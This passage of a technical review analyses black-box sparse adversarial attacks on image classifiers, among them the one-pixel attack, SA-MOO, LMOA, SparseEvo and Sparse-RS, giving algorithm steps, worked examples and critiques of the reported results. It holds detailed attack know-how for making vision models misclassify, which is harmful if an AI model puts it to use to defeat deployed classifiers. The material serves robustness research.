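where F is a constant between 0 and 2. This is the mutation step. Recombination, which Storn and Price call crossover, then takes some numbers from v and the rest from candidate i. The result replaces candidate i if its fitness is better, and otherwise candidate i stays. Every member of the population faces one such challenge per generation.

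The size of each step depends on the differences between candidates. The candidates start far apart, so the search takes large steps at first. As they gather in one region, the steps automatically become smaller.

Storn and Price warn that a search that accepts only improvements can get trapped in a local minimum. Keeping many candidates reduces this risk, because good candidates elsewhere can help trapped ones escape. In their first comparison, on ten test problems with two to 30 parameters, differential evolution was the only one of three methods to find every global minimum. The other two were versions of simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate.

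### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, applied this method to the smallest possible pixel budget. A candidate consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. With F = 0.5, one update on a 32×32 image might go as follows:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate r1 | 12 | 20 | 180 | 40 | 90 |
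| Candidate r2 | 18 | 9 | 250 | 100 | 30 |
| Candidate r3 | 10 | 15 | 130 | 60 | 70 |
| Half of r2 − r3 | 4 | −3 | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| New candidate | 16 | 17 | 240 | 60 | 70 |

The new candidate paints the pixel in column 16, row 17 a strong red. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.64 for this image and 0.71 for candidate i's image, the new candidate takes candidate i's place. The three candidates that produced it stay where they are. (The formula printed in the paper adds r2 and r3 instead of subtracting them. That would give a red value of 370 here, well above the maximum of 255, so it is presumably a misprint.)

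Su and colleagues used no crossover and ran a population of 400 for at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries per attack. On CIFAR-10, the fitness was the probability of a chosen wrong class, and on ImageNet it was the probability of the true class, which the attack tried to lower.

They ran the CIFAR-10 experiments on two sets of images, with very different results:

| Network | Altered images, any wrong class | Original test set, any wrong class | Original test set, chosen class |
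|---|---|---|---|
| All convolution network | 68.7% | 22.6% | 3.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 35.2% | 4.9% |
| VGG-16 | 63.5% | 31.4% | 6.0% |

The first column of results comes from a version of CIFAR-10 on the competition site Kaggle, in which some images are rotated, clipped or blurred, or already contain a few bad pixels. Su and colleagues also included images from this version that the network had misclassified before the attack. The second column comes from the original test set, where they attacked only correctly classified images, so it is the better estimate of how often changing one pixel fools these networks on ordinary images. The paper's abstract nevertheless gives the higher figures first.

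The attack succeeded on up to a third of correctly classified images. Su and colleagues report that an earlier score-based local search had fooled versions of two of these networks on about 98% of images by changing about 30 pixels.

For ImageNet, they attacked AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on 150 images and succeeded on 16.04%, or 24 images. The wrong class it predicted had an average probability of only 22.91%. The fitness function rewarded lowering the probability of the true class, but not raising that of any particular wrong class.

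### Why the method scales badly

Each additional pixel adds five numbers to a candidate. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses the same encoding and joins the groups of five end to end. Six pixels need 30 numbers, the same number as in the largest problem in Storn and Price's first comparison. The 78 pixels of the traffic-light example would need 390.

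A longer list also makes improvement less likely, because without crossover every update changes all the numbers. If a ten-pixel candidate has nine good pixels and one useless one, an update moves all ten and usually loses the nine good positions. Crossover would help by letting the new candidate keep some of the old numbers.

The order of the pixels in a candidate's list creates another difficulty. Listing pixel P before pixel Q produces the same image as listing Q before P, but the difference between the two lists is not zero. Adding half of that difference to a third candidate therefore moves its pixels, even though the first two candidates produce identical images. Five pixels can be listed in 120 orders, and the method treats each order as a separate candidate.

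Image size affects the search even when only one pixel is changed. An initial population of 400 candidates can cover up to 39% of the pixel positions in a CIFAR-10 image, but less than 1% of those in the 227×227 images that Su and colleagues used for ImageNet. They kept the same query limit for both, though the larger images have 50 times as many positions.

Arithmetic on differences also works poorly for pixel positions. If changing a pixel in either column 10 or column 18 lowers the margin, there is no particular reason to expect that changing one in column 14 will too. The arithmetic works better for colour, because similar colours tend to have similar effects.

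For a single pixel, an exhaustive search can even take fewer queries than an evolutionary one. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, point out that a full search of a 224×224 image needs 8 × 50,176 queries, or about 401,000, if each colour channel is limited to its two extreme values. The same calculation gives 8,192 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, while Su and colleagues' attack used an average of 12,400 to 20,000 on the Kaggle images, depending on the network. The full search would find every pixel that works in an extreme colour, but it could miss one that works only in an intermediate colour.

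Full search becomes impractical at two pixels, where it needs about 34 million queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 81 billion for an ImageNet image. An evolutionary attack can still run, but it also needs more queries as the number of pixels grows. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, rejected the one-pixel encoding for larger changes for this reason. Their attack covers a rectangle with part of another image. Four numbers for two opposite corners define the rectangle, however many pixels lie inside, but this encoding does not work for scattered pixels.

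### Comparing candidates on two objectives

The one-pixel attack fixes the number of pixels in advance and lets their colours change by any amount. An attacker may prefer a perturbation that fools the model and is also small. The attacker could combine these aims in a weighted sum, but the result would then depend on the weights. Multi-objective evolution keeps the aims separate and compares candidates by Pareto dominance.

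Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, give the standard definition. Let f₁, …, fₘ be the quantities to minimise. Candidate a dominates candidate b if

fᵢ(a) ≤ fᵢ(b) for every i, and fⱼ(a) < fⱼ(b) for at least one j.

One candidate dominates another if it is no worse on any objective and better on at least one. A candidate is Pareto optimal if no possible candidate dominates it, and the objective values of all Pareto optimal candidates form the Pareto front.

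Here are five candidates with two objectives, the margin and the ℓ2 norm of the change:

| Candidate | Margin | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged image | 0.9 | 0 |
| A | 0.4 | 2 |
| B | −0.1 | 5 |
| C | −0.3 | 6 |
| D | 0.5 | 4 |

A dominates D because it has both a lower margin and a smaller change. None of A, B, C and the unchanged image dominates another, so ordinary dominance treats these four as equally good, even though only B and C fool the model. The unchanged image can never be dominated, because no change has a norm smaller than zero. A search that ranks candidates this way can fill much of its population with small changes that do not fool the model.

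### Putting misclassification first

Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, changed the comparison to avoid this. In their attack, SA-MOO, one candidate beats another in any of these cases:

- It fools the model and the other does not.
- Both fool the model, and its ℓ2 norm is smaller.
- Neither fools the model, and its loss is lower. (For untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin.)

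In the table above, the order becomes B, C, A, D and then the unchanged image. The rule can rank any two candidates except exact ties, so the search no longer has the trade-offs that usually define multi-objective search. The attack first lowers the loss until the label changes, then shrinks the perturbation while keeping the label wrong.

The rule uses the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, not its pixel count. SA-MOO limits the change in each colour channel to −1, 0 or 1 on the 0–1 scale, so the squared ℓ2 norm equals the number of changed channel values, ignoring the clipping to valid colours. Williams and Li argue that minimising the ℓ2 norm therefore minimises the pixel count, but this is only roughly true. Changing one channel in each of three pixels gives a norm of √3, while changing all three channels in two pixels gives √6. The rule ranks the first perturbation higher, though it changes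 more pixels.

The search uses a population of only two candidates and starts with 24 random pixels on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet. Crossover exchanges a few pixels between the two candidates, and mutation replaces a fraction of the pixels with randomly chosen others. A pixel no longer counts as perturbed when the change in all three of its channels is 0. Williams and Li found that removing crossover left the success rates identical to the last digit. They had expected little effect, since two candidates soon become alike and have little left to exchange.

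They allowed 1,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image and 5,000 per ImageNet image, and attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per network. The table shows success rates and average pixel counts for their rule and for ordinary Pareto dominance. The CIFAR-10 network is adversarially trained.

| Attack | SA-MOO's rule | Ordinary dominance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 84.4%, 15.0 pixels | 82.5%, 19.6 pixels |
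| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 44.2%, 18.4 pixels | 8.6%, 23.5 pixels |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, any wrong class | 97.6%, 130.6 pixels | 86.3%, 133.8 pixels |

The rule makes the most difference in targeted attacks, which take longer to succeed and so give the population more time to fill with small, useless changes. Sparse-RS, a random search with a single candidate, did nearly as well when Williams and Li added the same rule to it, with 83.5% and 21.1 pixels in the first row.

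On ImageNet, the attack removed only about 19 of its 150 starting pixels on average. It is good at finding some perturbation within a small number of queries, but 131 pixels is probably far from the minimum for most of these images. (The paper's figures for the ℓ2 norm are also too large to be ordinary norms. It gives 8.0 for the attack in the first row, but 15 pixels on a 0–1 scale allow at most √45, or about 6.7. The figures may be squared.)

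Williams and Li also report higher success rates than three white-box attacks, but this comparison is not very informative. In their tests, GreedyFool changed about 1,000 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, each by a tiny amount. GreedyFool is meant to change few pixels, so it cannot have been running under suitable settings.

### Searching only the important pixels

A larger image gives evolutionary search more pixels to consider, many of them background. Wang and colleagues' attack, LMOA, excludes the background using class activation mapping, which highlights the regions a network relies on for its decision. Computing this map requires access to the network's internals, so LMOA uses a proxy, a different network that the attacker controls. The search may then change only pixels where the map is not zero.

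If the map covers a quarter of a 224×224 image, 12,544 pixels remain, and the number of possible 20-pixel sets falls by a factor of about a trillion. In *PISA*, Wang, Yin and colleagues later cut the search further by considering only one of every two neighbouring pixels in the highlighted region.

Both methods assume that the best pixels lie in the regions the proxy relies on. If the attacked network relies on a different region, such as the road behind the traffic light, the search can never reach the pixels there, however many queries it makes.

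LMOA reached a success rate of almost 100% on ImageNet, but this does not show that it needs few pixels. Wang and colleagues began with three objectives: the probability of the true class, the pixel count and the ℓ2 norm. They then dropped the pixel count, arguing that it often agrees with the ℓ2 norm. But the two can disagree sharply when colours are unrestricted, and minimising the ℓ2 norm may change every pixel slightly instead of one pixel strongly. Restricting the search to salient pixels could be just as useful in an attack that does count pixels, but LMOA's success rate is not evidence of that.

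### Recent work

Differential evolution is still the dominant method for one-pixel attacks, according to *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which covers 32 studies from 2017 to 2026. More recent variants are designed to use fewer queries or to choose pixels with saliency maps. The review also found that the studies use too narrow a range of datasets and no standard form of evaluation, which makes it hard to tell how much the variants improve on the original.

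In one of the few direct comparisons, Roith and colleagues reran the one-pixel attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and tested other search methods on the same task. They focused on consensus-based optimisation, in which every candidate drifts towards a weighted average of the whole population and also moves at random, with larger random movements for candidates far from the average. The weight of a candidate with loss f is proportional to exp(−αf). With α = 5 and three candidates with losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are 87%, 12% and 2%, so the average lies close to the best candidate. Unlike differential evolution, this method uses the sizes of the losses as well as their order.

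The success rates were:

| Method | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| One candidate with random changes | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Natural evolution strategy | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |

The 15.4% for AlexNet is close to the 16.04% that Su and colleagues reported from a much smaller sample. The first two methods differ by at most four images in 1,000, so neither is clearly better at finding a pixel that works. Consensus-based optimisation was faster when it succeeded. On AlexNet, its successful attacks took a median of 310 queries, compared with 785 for differential evolution. Averaged over all images, the two methods used almost the same number of queries, because most attacks failed and ran to the limit of 40,000.

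The natural evolution strategy did worst. It estimates a gradient by averaging samples taken close to the current candidate, so it faces the obstacles that evolutionary search is supposed to avoid. Roith and colleagues' default sampling width is 0.001, with positions scaled from 0 to 1. If they used that default in this test, a typical sample moved the position by about a fifth of a pixel's width, so most samples stayed on the same pixel and the estimate contained little information about where else to look.

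The ranking is different in dense attacks, where every pixel may change. In targeted ImageNet attacks on Inception-v3 that add a coarse pattern to the whole image, the natural evolution strategy failed on 1.7% of images and consensus-based optimisation on 3.5%. Results from dense attacks are therefore a poor guide to which search method suits sparse ones. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) consider the effect of the search method on score-based attacks under-explored in general.

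Two other recent evolutionary attacks do not limit the number of pixels, and neither offers a better way to choose a few. In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) evolve the input of a network that generates images, so each candidate is a new picture. They report success rates of up to 35% for handwritten digits and 75% for pictures of objects. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) evolves perturbations that balance the strength of the attack against its visibility.

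## How does evolutionary search work when the model returns only a label?

When the model returns only a label, evolutionary search starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and restores original pixels for as long as the label stays wrong. The attacker uses the label only to check whether the model still misclassifies a candidate. The attacker can then rank the candidates that pass by how far each one is from the original image, which doesn't require the model.

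*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out that a label-only attack has to search in a narrow region around the decision boundary. Starting from the original image would waste almost every query, because the label usually stays the same whichever pixel changes, so the search can't rank the candidates.

A targeted attack can start from any photograph that the model assigns to the target class. For an untargeted attack, the attacker can add noise to the original until the label changes. Vo and colleagues considered three kinds of noise and found that salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was the most effective.

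### Pointwise, the greedy attack

Before SparseEvo, the main label-only sparse attack was Pointwise. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) devised it in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* to test a handwritten-digit classifier they had designed to resist attacks. As Vo and colleagues describe it, the attack picks one colour channel of one pixel at random, resets it to its original value and queries the model. It keeps each reset if the label stays wrong and undoes it otherwise.

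A few thousand queries can test each of the 784 values in an MNIST digit several times, but 20,000 queries can test at most 13% of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture. A pixel counts as changed until all three of its channels have their original values again. If an attack has restored a random share f of the values, it has therefore fully restored only about f³ of the pixels, or 0.03% after 10,000 successful queries and 0.23% after 20,000.

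In targeted attacks on ImageNet, Vo and colleagues measured a median sparsity of 0.9997 at 10,000 queries and 0.9975 at 20,000, meaning Pointwise had restored 0.03% and 0.25% of the pixels. These figures are so close to the formula's predictions that nearly every reset must have succeeded, and Pointwise ran out of queries long before it had to identify which pixels mattered.

### How SparseEvo represents a candidate

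SparseEvo restores whole pixels, many at a time. A candidate is a mask v with one bit per pixel. A 1 means that the pixel takes its colour from the starting image, s, and a 0 means that it keeps its colour from the original, x. The altered image is therefore

x′ᵢ = (1 − vᵢ)xᵢ + vᵢsᵢ

for every pixel i, with the same bit applied to all three channels.

Unlike a candidate in the one-pixel attack, a mask contains no colours and has the same length however many pixels change. For an image of N pixels, the search space is {0,1}ᴺ, the set of all strings of N bits. An ImageNet picture has about 10¹⁵¹⁰⁴ possible masks, compared with about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible altered images if each pixel could take any of the 16.8 million colours of an ordinary digital image. There are still far too many masks to search exhaustively, but the attacker knows from the outset that the mask of all 1s works.

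Searching over masks does not make the problem easier in the worst case. In the Vertex Cover reduction described earlier, the original image is all black. If the starting image is all white, each mask selects a set of vertices, and the smallest successful mask is the smallest vertex cover.

The fitness function, where lower is better, is

g(v) = ‖x′ − x‖₂ if the label is wrong, and ∞ if it is not.

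In a targeted attack, "wrong" means the chosen target class. Computing the distance requires no queries, so each candidate requires exactly one query, to get its label.

### The steps of the algorithm

The attack runs as follows:

1. **Initialise.** Make a mask with a 1 wherever the starting image differs from the original. Clear a fixed number of its bits at random, which restores those pixels, and query the model. If the label is still wrong, add the mask to the population. If not, try another random selection. Continue until there are ten masks.
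2. **Recombine.** Choose two masks at random, leaving out the best one. Build a third by taking each bit from one or the other with equal probability (uniform crossover). Then combine this third mask with the best one by AND, so a bit stays 1 only if both have a 1 there.
3. **Mutate.** Clear a small fraction μ of the remaining 1s at random.
4. **Select.** Query the model with the new image. If its fitness is better than that of the worst mask in the population, replace the worst mask.
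5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the queries run out, and return the best mask.

Vo and colleagues took the idea of combining several candidates from differential evolution, but its arithmetic on differences does not work for bits, so they replaced it with crossover and AND. They initialised each mask by clearing 0.4% of the image's pixels, which is 200 pixels for ImageNet and four for CIFAR-10. The mutation rate μ depended on the task:

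| | Any wrong class | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4% | 1% |
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 0.1% |

### One generation on eight pixels

Here is a greyscale image of eight pixels, with a starting image that the model misclassifies:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Starting image | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
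| Difference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose the model gives the wrong label if pixels 2 and 7 both come from the starting image, or if pixels 1, 4 and 5 all do. The attacker doesn't know this. To keep the example short, the population has four masks, and initialisation clears one pixel from each:

| Mask | Bits | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 1.10 |
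| B | 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 | 1.17 |
| C | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 1.04 |
| D | 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1.14 |

All four images have the wrong label. C is the best mask, because restoring pixel 8 undoes the largest difference, and B is the worst. Suppose the random choice falls on A and D, which differ only at pixels 2 and 3, and crossover takes bit 2 from D and bit 3 from A:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Crossover of A and D | 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
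| AND with C | 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| Mutation clears pixel 6 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 |

The new mask, E, keeps pixels 1, 4, 5 and 7 from the starting image. Because 1, 4 and 5 are all there, the label is still wrong. The distance is 0.77, so E replaces B and becomes the best mask. One query has reduced the number of changed pixels from seven to four.

It has also made the smallest solution unreachable. Changing only pixels 2 and 7 would have been enough, but E has a 0 at pixel 2, so AND will put a 0 there in every later mask. The search can still clear pixel 7, but it then stops at pixels 1, 4 and 5 with a distance of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for the two-pixel solution.

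### What the equations imply

The same thing happens in an image of any size. It follows from the recombination, mutation and selection rules in four steps:

1. AND can only clear bits of the best mask, and mutation only clears more. The pixels changed by any new mask are therefore a subset of those changed by the best mask.
2. Each pixel with a 1 adds a positive amount to the squared distance. If the new mask clears at least one pixel, it is closer to the original than the best mask is.
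3. If the label is wrong, the new mask therefore enters the population and becomes the best. If the label is right, the fitness is infinite and the attack discards the mask.
4. Each best mask is thus a subset of the one before it, and a pixel cleared from the best mask never returns.

The choice of norm hardly matters in this process. A mask that changes a strict subset of the pixels has a lower ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norm, so all three would accept the same new masks. In SA-MOO, the attack by Williams and Li, minimising the ℓ2 norm could favour the perturbation with more pixels, but that can't happen when one set of pixels contains the other. Vo and colleagues report that the ℓ2 norm worked better than the ℓ1 norm, but under the published rules the norm can affect only the ranking of the ten initial masks.

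Recombination also stops having any effect after nine acceptances. Each accepted mask replaces the worst one, so nine acceptances remove all the initial masks except the initial best. The population is then a chain of ten masks, each a subset of the one before. Wherever the best mask has a 1, all the others do too, so crossover between any two masks produces a 1 there. Combining the result with the best mask by AND therefore leaves the best mask unchanged. From then on, only mutation clears pixels, so the other nine masks no longer influence the search.

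This limits how much recombination can contribute. It can clear a pixel only if one of the nine other initial masks lacks it. Each of those masks lacks 200 pixels on ImageNet, so recombination can clear at most 1,800 of the 50,176 pixels, or 3.6%, over the whole attack. In an untargeted attack, the noise may cover only part of the image, so those 1,800 pixels could be a larger share of the pixels that need restoring. Under these rules, the population soon loses its diversity, which Vo and colleagues describe as a key factor in finding better masks.

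### Where the search gets stuck

Mutation clears several pixels at a time while the mask is large. At a rate of 0.4%, it clears 200 of 50,000 pixels, but when fewer than 250 are left, 0.4% is less than one pixel. The search must then round up to one, since it goes on to reach much smaller sets.

The last stage is slow. Suppose 500 pixels remain, of which 40 are indispensable and the rest can be removed in any order. If each query tries to remove one random pixel, removing the other 460 takes 460 successful queries and, on average, about 270 failed ones. Most failures come near the end, when nearly all the remaining pixels are indispensable. Removing the last dispensable pixel takes 41 queries on average.

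The search ends at a set from which it cannot remove any single pixel, though a different set might be smaller. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the same outcome as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)" for a white-box attack that shrinks a set of pixels by elimination.

How much smaller the set of changed pixels gets depends on the network. For example, in a Vertex Cover network for a graph with one central vertex joined to 99 others, changing the central pixel alone changes the label. Suppose a search starts with all 100 pixels changed and removes them from the set at random, one at a time. If it removes an outer pixel first, the central pixel has to stay, and the search ends with that pixel alone. But in one run out of 100, it removes the central pixel first, and all 99 outer pixels have to stay.

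A search that restores one pixel at a time can miss a smaller solution even when that solution is a subset of the pixels already changed. Suppose the label is wrong exactly when pixel R is changed and pixels P and Q are either both changed or both unchanged. If all three are changed, restoring any one of them brings back the right label, so the search is stuck at three. Restoring P and Q together would leave only R changed, and the label would still be wrong.

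Vo and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice. In targeted attacks on 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, the mean sparsity fell from 0.36 at 500 queries to 0.025, or about 26 pixels, at 2,000, and was still 0.025 at 20,000. The last 18,000 attempts to remove pixels achieved almost nothing, even though there are only 26 ways to remove a single pixel from a set of 26.

### What fixing the colours costs

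SparseEvo gives each pixel only one alternative colour, its colour in the starting image, which may be a poor choice. Suppose the margin is 0.9, and brightening any one of a group of greyscale pixels lowers it by the same amount. If these pixels have a value of 0.5 in the original image, turning two of them white lowers the margin by 1, which is enough. But if they have a value of 0.6 in the starting image, changing each one lowers the margin by only 0.1, so the attack needs ten. If they are darker in the starting image than in the original, changing them raises the margin. Pixels that have the same colour in both images can't change.

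SparseEvo searches only for which pixels to change and takes their new colours from a starting image. The smallest set it can find is therefore the smallest that works with that image, which may be larger than the true minimum. The attacker can try other starting images, but each attempt uses more queries.

Salt-and-pepper noise may work well for untargeted attacks partly because of its colours. Black and white are extreme values, so each changed pixel tends to have a large effect, and the pixels the noise missed already have their original colours. In a targeted attack, the colours come from an unrelated photograph, and most are neither extreme nor chosen for their effect on the model.

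*RLGPA* allows a rough comparison with an attack that has neither restriction. In targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, SparseEvo reached a median of about 19 pixels after 2,000 queries. A targeted version of the white-box attack σ-zero changed a median of about 11 channel values, in at most 11 pixels. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of fixed colours, because σ-zero also uses gradients and can bring back pixels it dropped earlier.

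### Results on convolutional networks

Vo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images. The table gives the median number of changed pixels, converted from their sparsity figures, and the success rate:

| Task | Queries | SparseEvo | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 500 | 5 pixels, 99.2% | 8 pixels, 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 2,000 | 26 pixels, 99.6% | 805 pixels, 0% |
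| ImageNet, any wrong class | 5,000 | 40 pixels, 99.0% | 60 pixels, 77.0% |
| ImageNet, chosen class | 10,000 | 2,564 pixels, 48.5% | 50,161 pixels, 0% |
| ImageNet, chosen class | 20,000 | 381 pixels, 99.1% | 50,051 pixels, 0% |

The 40 pixels in the third row correspond to a sparsity of 0.0008. SparseEvo reached that median by 2,000 queries. Another 3,000 queries raised its success rate from 96.5% to 99.0% but did not lower the median. Pointwise does reasonably well in untargeted attacks, where it probably has much less to restore because salt-and-pepper noise doesn't have to change every pixel.

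The paper doesn't give the sparsity threshold for these success rates, but it does report how many of 100 ImageNet images the ResNet-50 still classified correctly at several thresholds. For targeted attacks with a sparsity limit of 0.03, those results imply success rates of 47.2% with 10,000 queries and 99.4% with 20,000, close to the 48.5% and 99.1% in the table. The untargeted rates fit a limit of about 0.004. If those were the limits, a successful targeted attack could change up to about 1,500 pixels and an untargeted one up to about 200.

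The sharp improvement between 10,000 and 20,000 queries is partly due to the mutation rate, which limits how quickly the attack can remove pixels. At a rate of 0.1%, going from 50,176 pixels to 381 would take at least 4,000 queries even if every one succeeded. In a separate test on 100 pairs of ImageNet images, the mean sparsity was 0.26 after 4,000 queries. At that mutation rate, about a third or more of the attempts must have succeeded on average. The model therefore still returns the target label after many random pixels are removed, and a higher mutation rate early in the attack might have saved queries.

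SparseEvo also did well against a ResNet-18 that was trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks and classified 83.87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its success rate was comparable to Pointwise's at 200 queries. At 500, it was higher than Pointwise's and comparable to that of PGD₀, a white-box attack that Vo and colleagues included for comparison. PGD₀ may have been easy to match, because on the ordinary ResNet-18 it needed a median of 72 pixels for a targeted attack, while SparseEvo needed 26.

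### Giving Pointwise larger steps

Because Pointwise restores only one value per query, Vo and colleagues also tested versions that restore several random values at once. The table gives the mean sparsity in targeted attacks on the 100 ImageNet pairs:

| Values restored per query | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original Pointwise) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
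| 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 128 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| SparseEvo | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Larger groups are faster at first but stall earlier. A group fails if it contains one or more indispensable values. If 1% of values are indispensable, a random group of eight avoids them all 92% of the time, but a group of 128 only 28% of the time. Groups of eight did best at 20,000 queries because they are small enough to succeed often and large enough for the attack to try all 150,528 values once.

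These versions still use groups of one fixed size, whereas SparseEvo's steps shrink with the mask, from about 50 pixels to one. They also restore channels separately. A mean sparsity of 0.35 means that 65% of the pixels are fully restored, which requires restoring about 87% of the channel values if the restored values are scattered at random. The best improved version therefore had about 13% of the channel values left to restore, which is much closer to SparseEvo's 1%, though the gap is still large.

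### Adapting a dense attack

Several label-only attacks minimise the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm and change every pixel. Vo and colleagues tested whether one of these, HopSkipJump, could produce sparse perturbations with an added projection like the one in PGD₀. After each step, their version sorts the pixels by how much they have changed, keeps the changes to k of them and restores the rest. It uses binary search to look for the smallest k that leaves the label wrong, then continues from the resulting image.

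On 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, the mean sparsity was 0.82 after 500 queries and 0.94 after 20,000, so the perturbations became less sparse as the attack went on. Vo and colleagues attribute this to the projection, which uses up many queries, and to the next HopSkipJump step, which changes the whole image again. The second reason is more convincing, because binary search over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image takes only about ten queries.

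The test may also be flawed. According to the paper, the method keeps the k pixels that differ least from the original image, whereas PGD₀ generally keeps those that differ most. If the description is accurate, the method discarded the changes most likely to matter, so its failure is weak evidence against adapting dense attacks. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) combines the two kinds of attack in another way, by starting from a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm and then minimising the ℓ2 and ℓ0 norms together.

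### Changing the recombination and mutation rules

Vo and colleagues also varied the parts of SparseEvo, in untargeted attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

- **Population size.** Populations of 10, 20, 40 and 50 reached almost the same sparsity after 200 queries. This fits the derivation above, in which the population soon stops mattering.
- **Mutation rate.** Of the rates from 1% to 4%, the highest was the fastest. They did not try higher ones, so the best rate may be above 4%.
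- **Recombination.** Combining the best mask with two random ones used fewer queries than combining three random masks or two.
- **Direction of mutation.** Clearing bits only was marginally better than a mixture in which 10% or 20% of the flips put pixels back.

The recombination test supports building on the best mask. The alternatives in the test do not start from that mask, so their offspring can be worse than it even when the label is wrong, and such a query makes no immediate progress. The test does not show whether crossover helps, because no version relied on mutation alone. Its result is therefore consistent with the finding that recombination soon has no effect.

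The last test is relevant to the problem of getting stuck, because putting pixels back would let the search recover a pixel like number 2 in the example above. Vo and colleagues found that it slowed the search a little. They measured how quickly sparsity fell, and in the early stages most pixels are dispensable, so putting any back is usually a waste. Any benefit would come after the ordinary search has stalled.

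### More recent label-only attacks

*MLA-CoE* (2026), a later evolutionary attack on models that assign several labels to one image, also removes pixels in groups to make a perturbation sparser. It does this as a separate step, dividing the changed inputs into K groups. For each group in turn, it resets each input with a fixed probability and queries the model to check that the labels are still the ones the attacker wants. This takes only K queries, but it goes through each group only once.

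*RLGPA* uses reinforcement learning to decide how large the groups should be and in what order to test them. Like SparseEvo, it never changes a value back after restoring it, and it takes its colours only from the starting image. The paper calls the method a heuristic, not a global optimiser.

*RLGPA* reports lower sparsity than SparseEvo at the full query budget in all its ResNet tests, but some of the advantage may come from how it measures sparsity. It restores individual channel values and reports the share of all channel values in the image that remain changed, while SparseEvo restores whole pixels. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, *RLGPA* reached a median sparsity of 0.0085, or about 26 channel values. These could be spread across nine to 26 pixels, compared with about 19 for SparseEvo in the same test, so either attack could have changed fewer pixels.

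The advantage is clearer in untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where *RLGPA* changed a median of about 60 channel values, and so at most that many pixels, while SparseEvo changed at least 115 pixels. However, SparseEvo's count is nearly three times the 40 pixels that Vo and colleagues reported for it on a ResNet-50 with the same number of queries. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the rerun of SparseEvo gave a median sparsity of 0.0215, more than four times the 0.0049 that Vo and colleagues reported. The median was the same at 200 and 500 queries, so the search had apparently stalled early. The two papers used different sets of images, and possibly different starting noise. Since SparseEvo can only remove pixels from its starting image, not recolour them, a poor start could account for much of the difference.

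## Is it evolution that helps, or simply keeping what works?

When the model returns scores, most of the benefit seems to come from keeping what works. A search that randomly changes a single candidate and keeps only measurable improvements can make the model misclassify most ImageNet images within a few hundred queries, without a population or recombination. This rule is called greedy acceptance. Evolutionary search does something similar in its selection step, so any further advantage would have to come from its other parts.

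### Sparse-RS: one candidate and random swaps

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, introduced the best-known search of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour, with every channel at 0 or 1. Query the model and record the loss.
2. Restore some of these pixels and replace them with the same number of random pixels from outside the set, again in random extreme colours.
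3. Query the model. If the loss is lower, keep the new set. If not, return to the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

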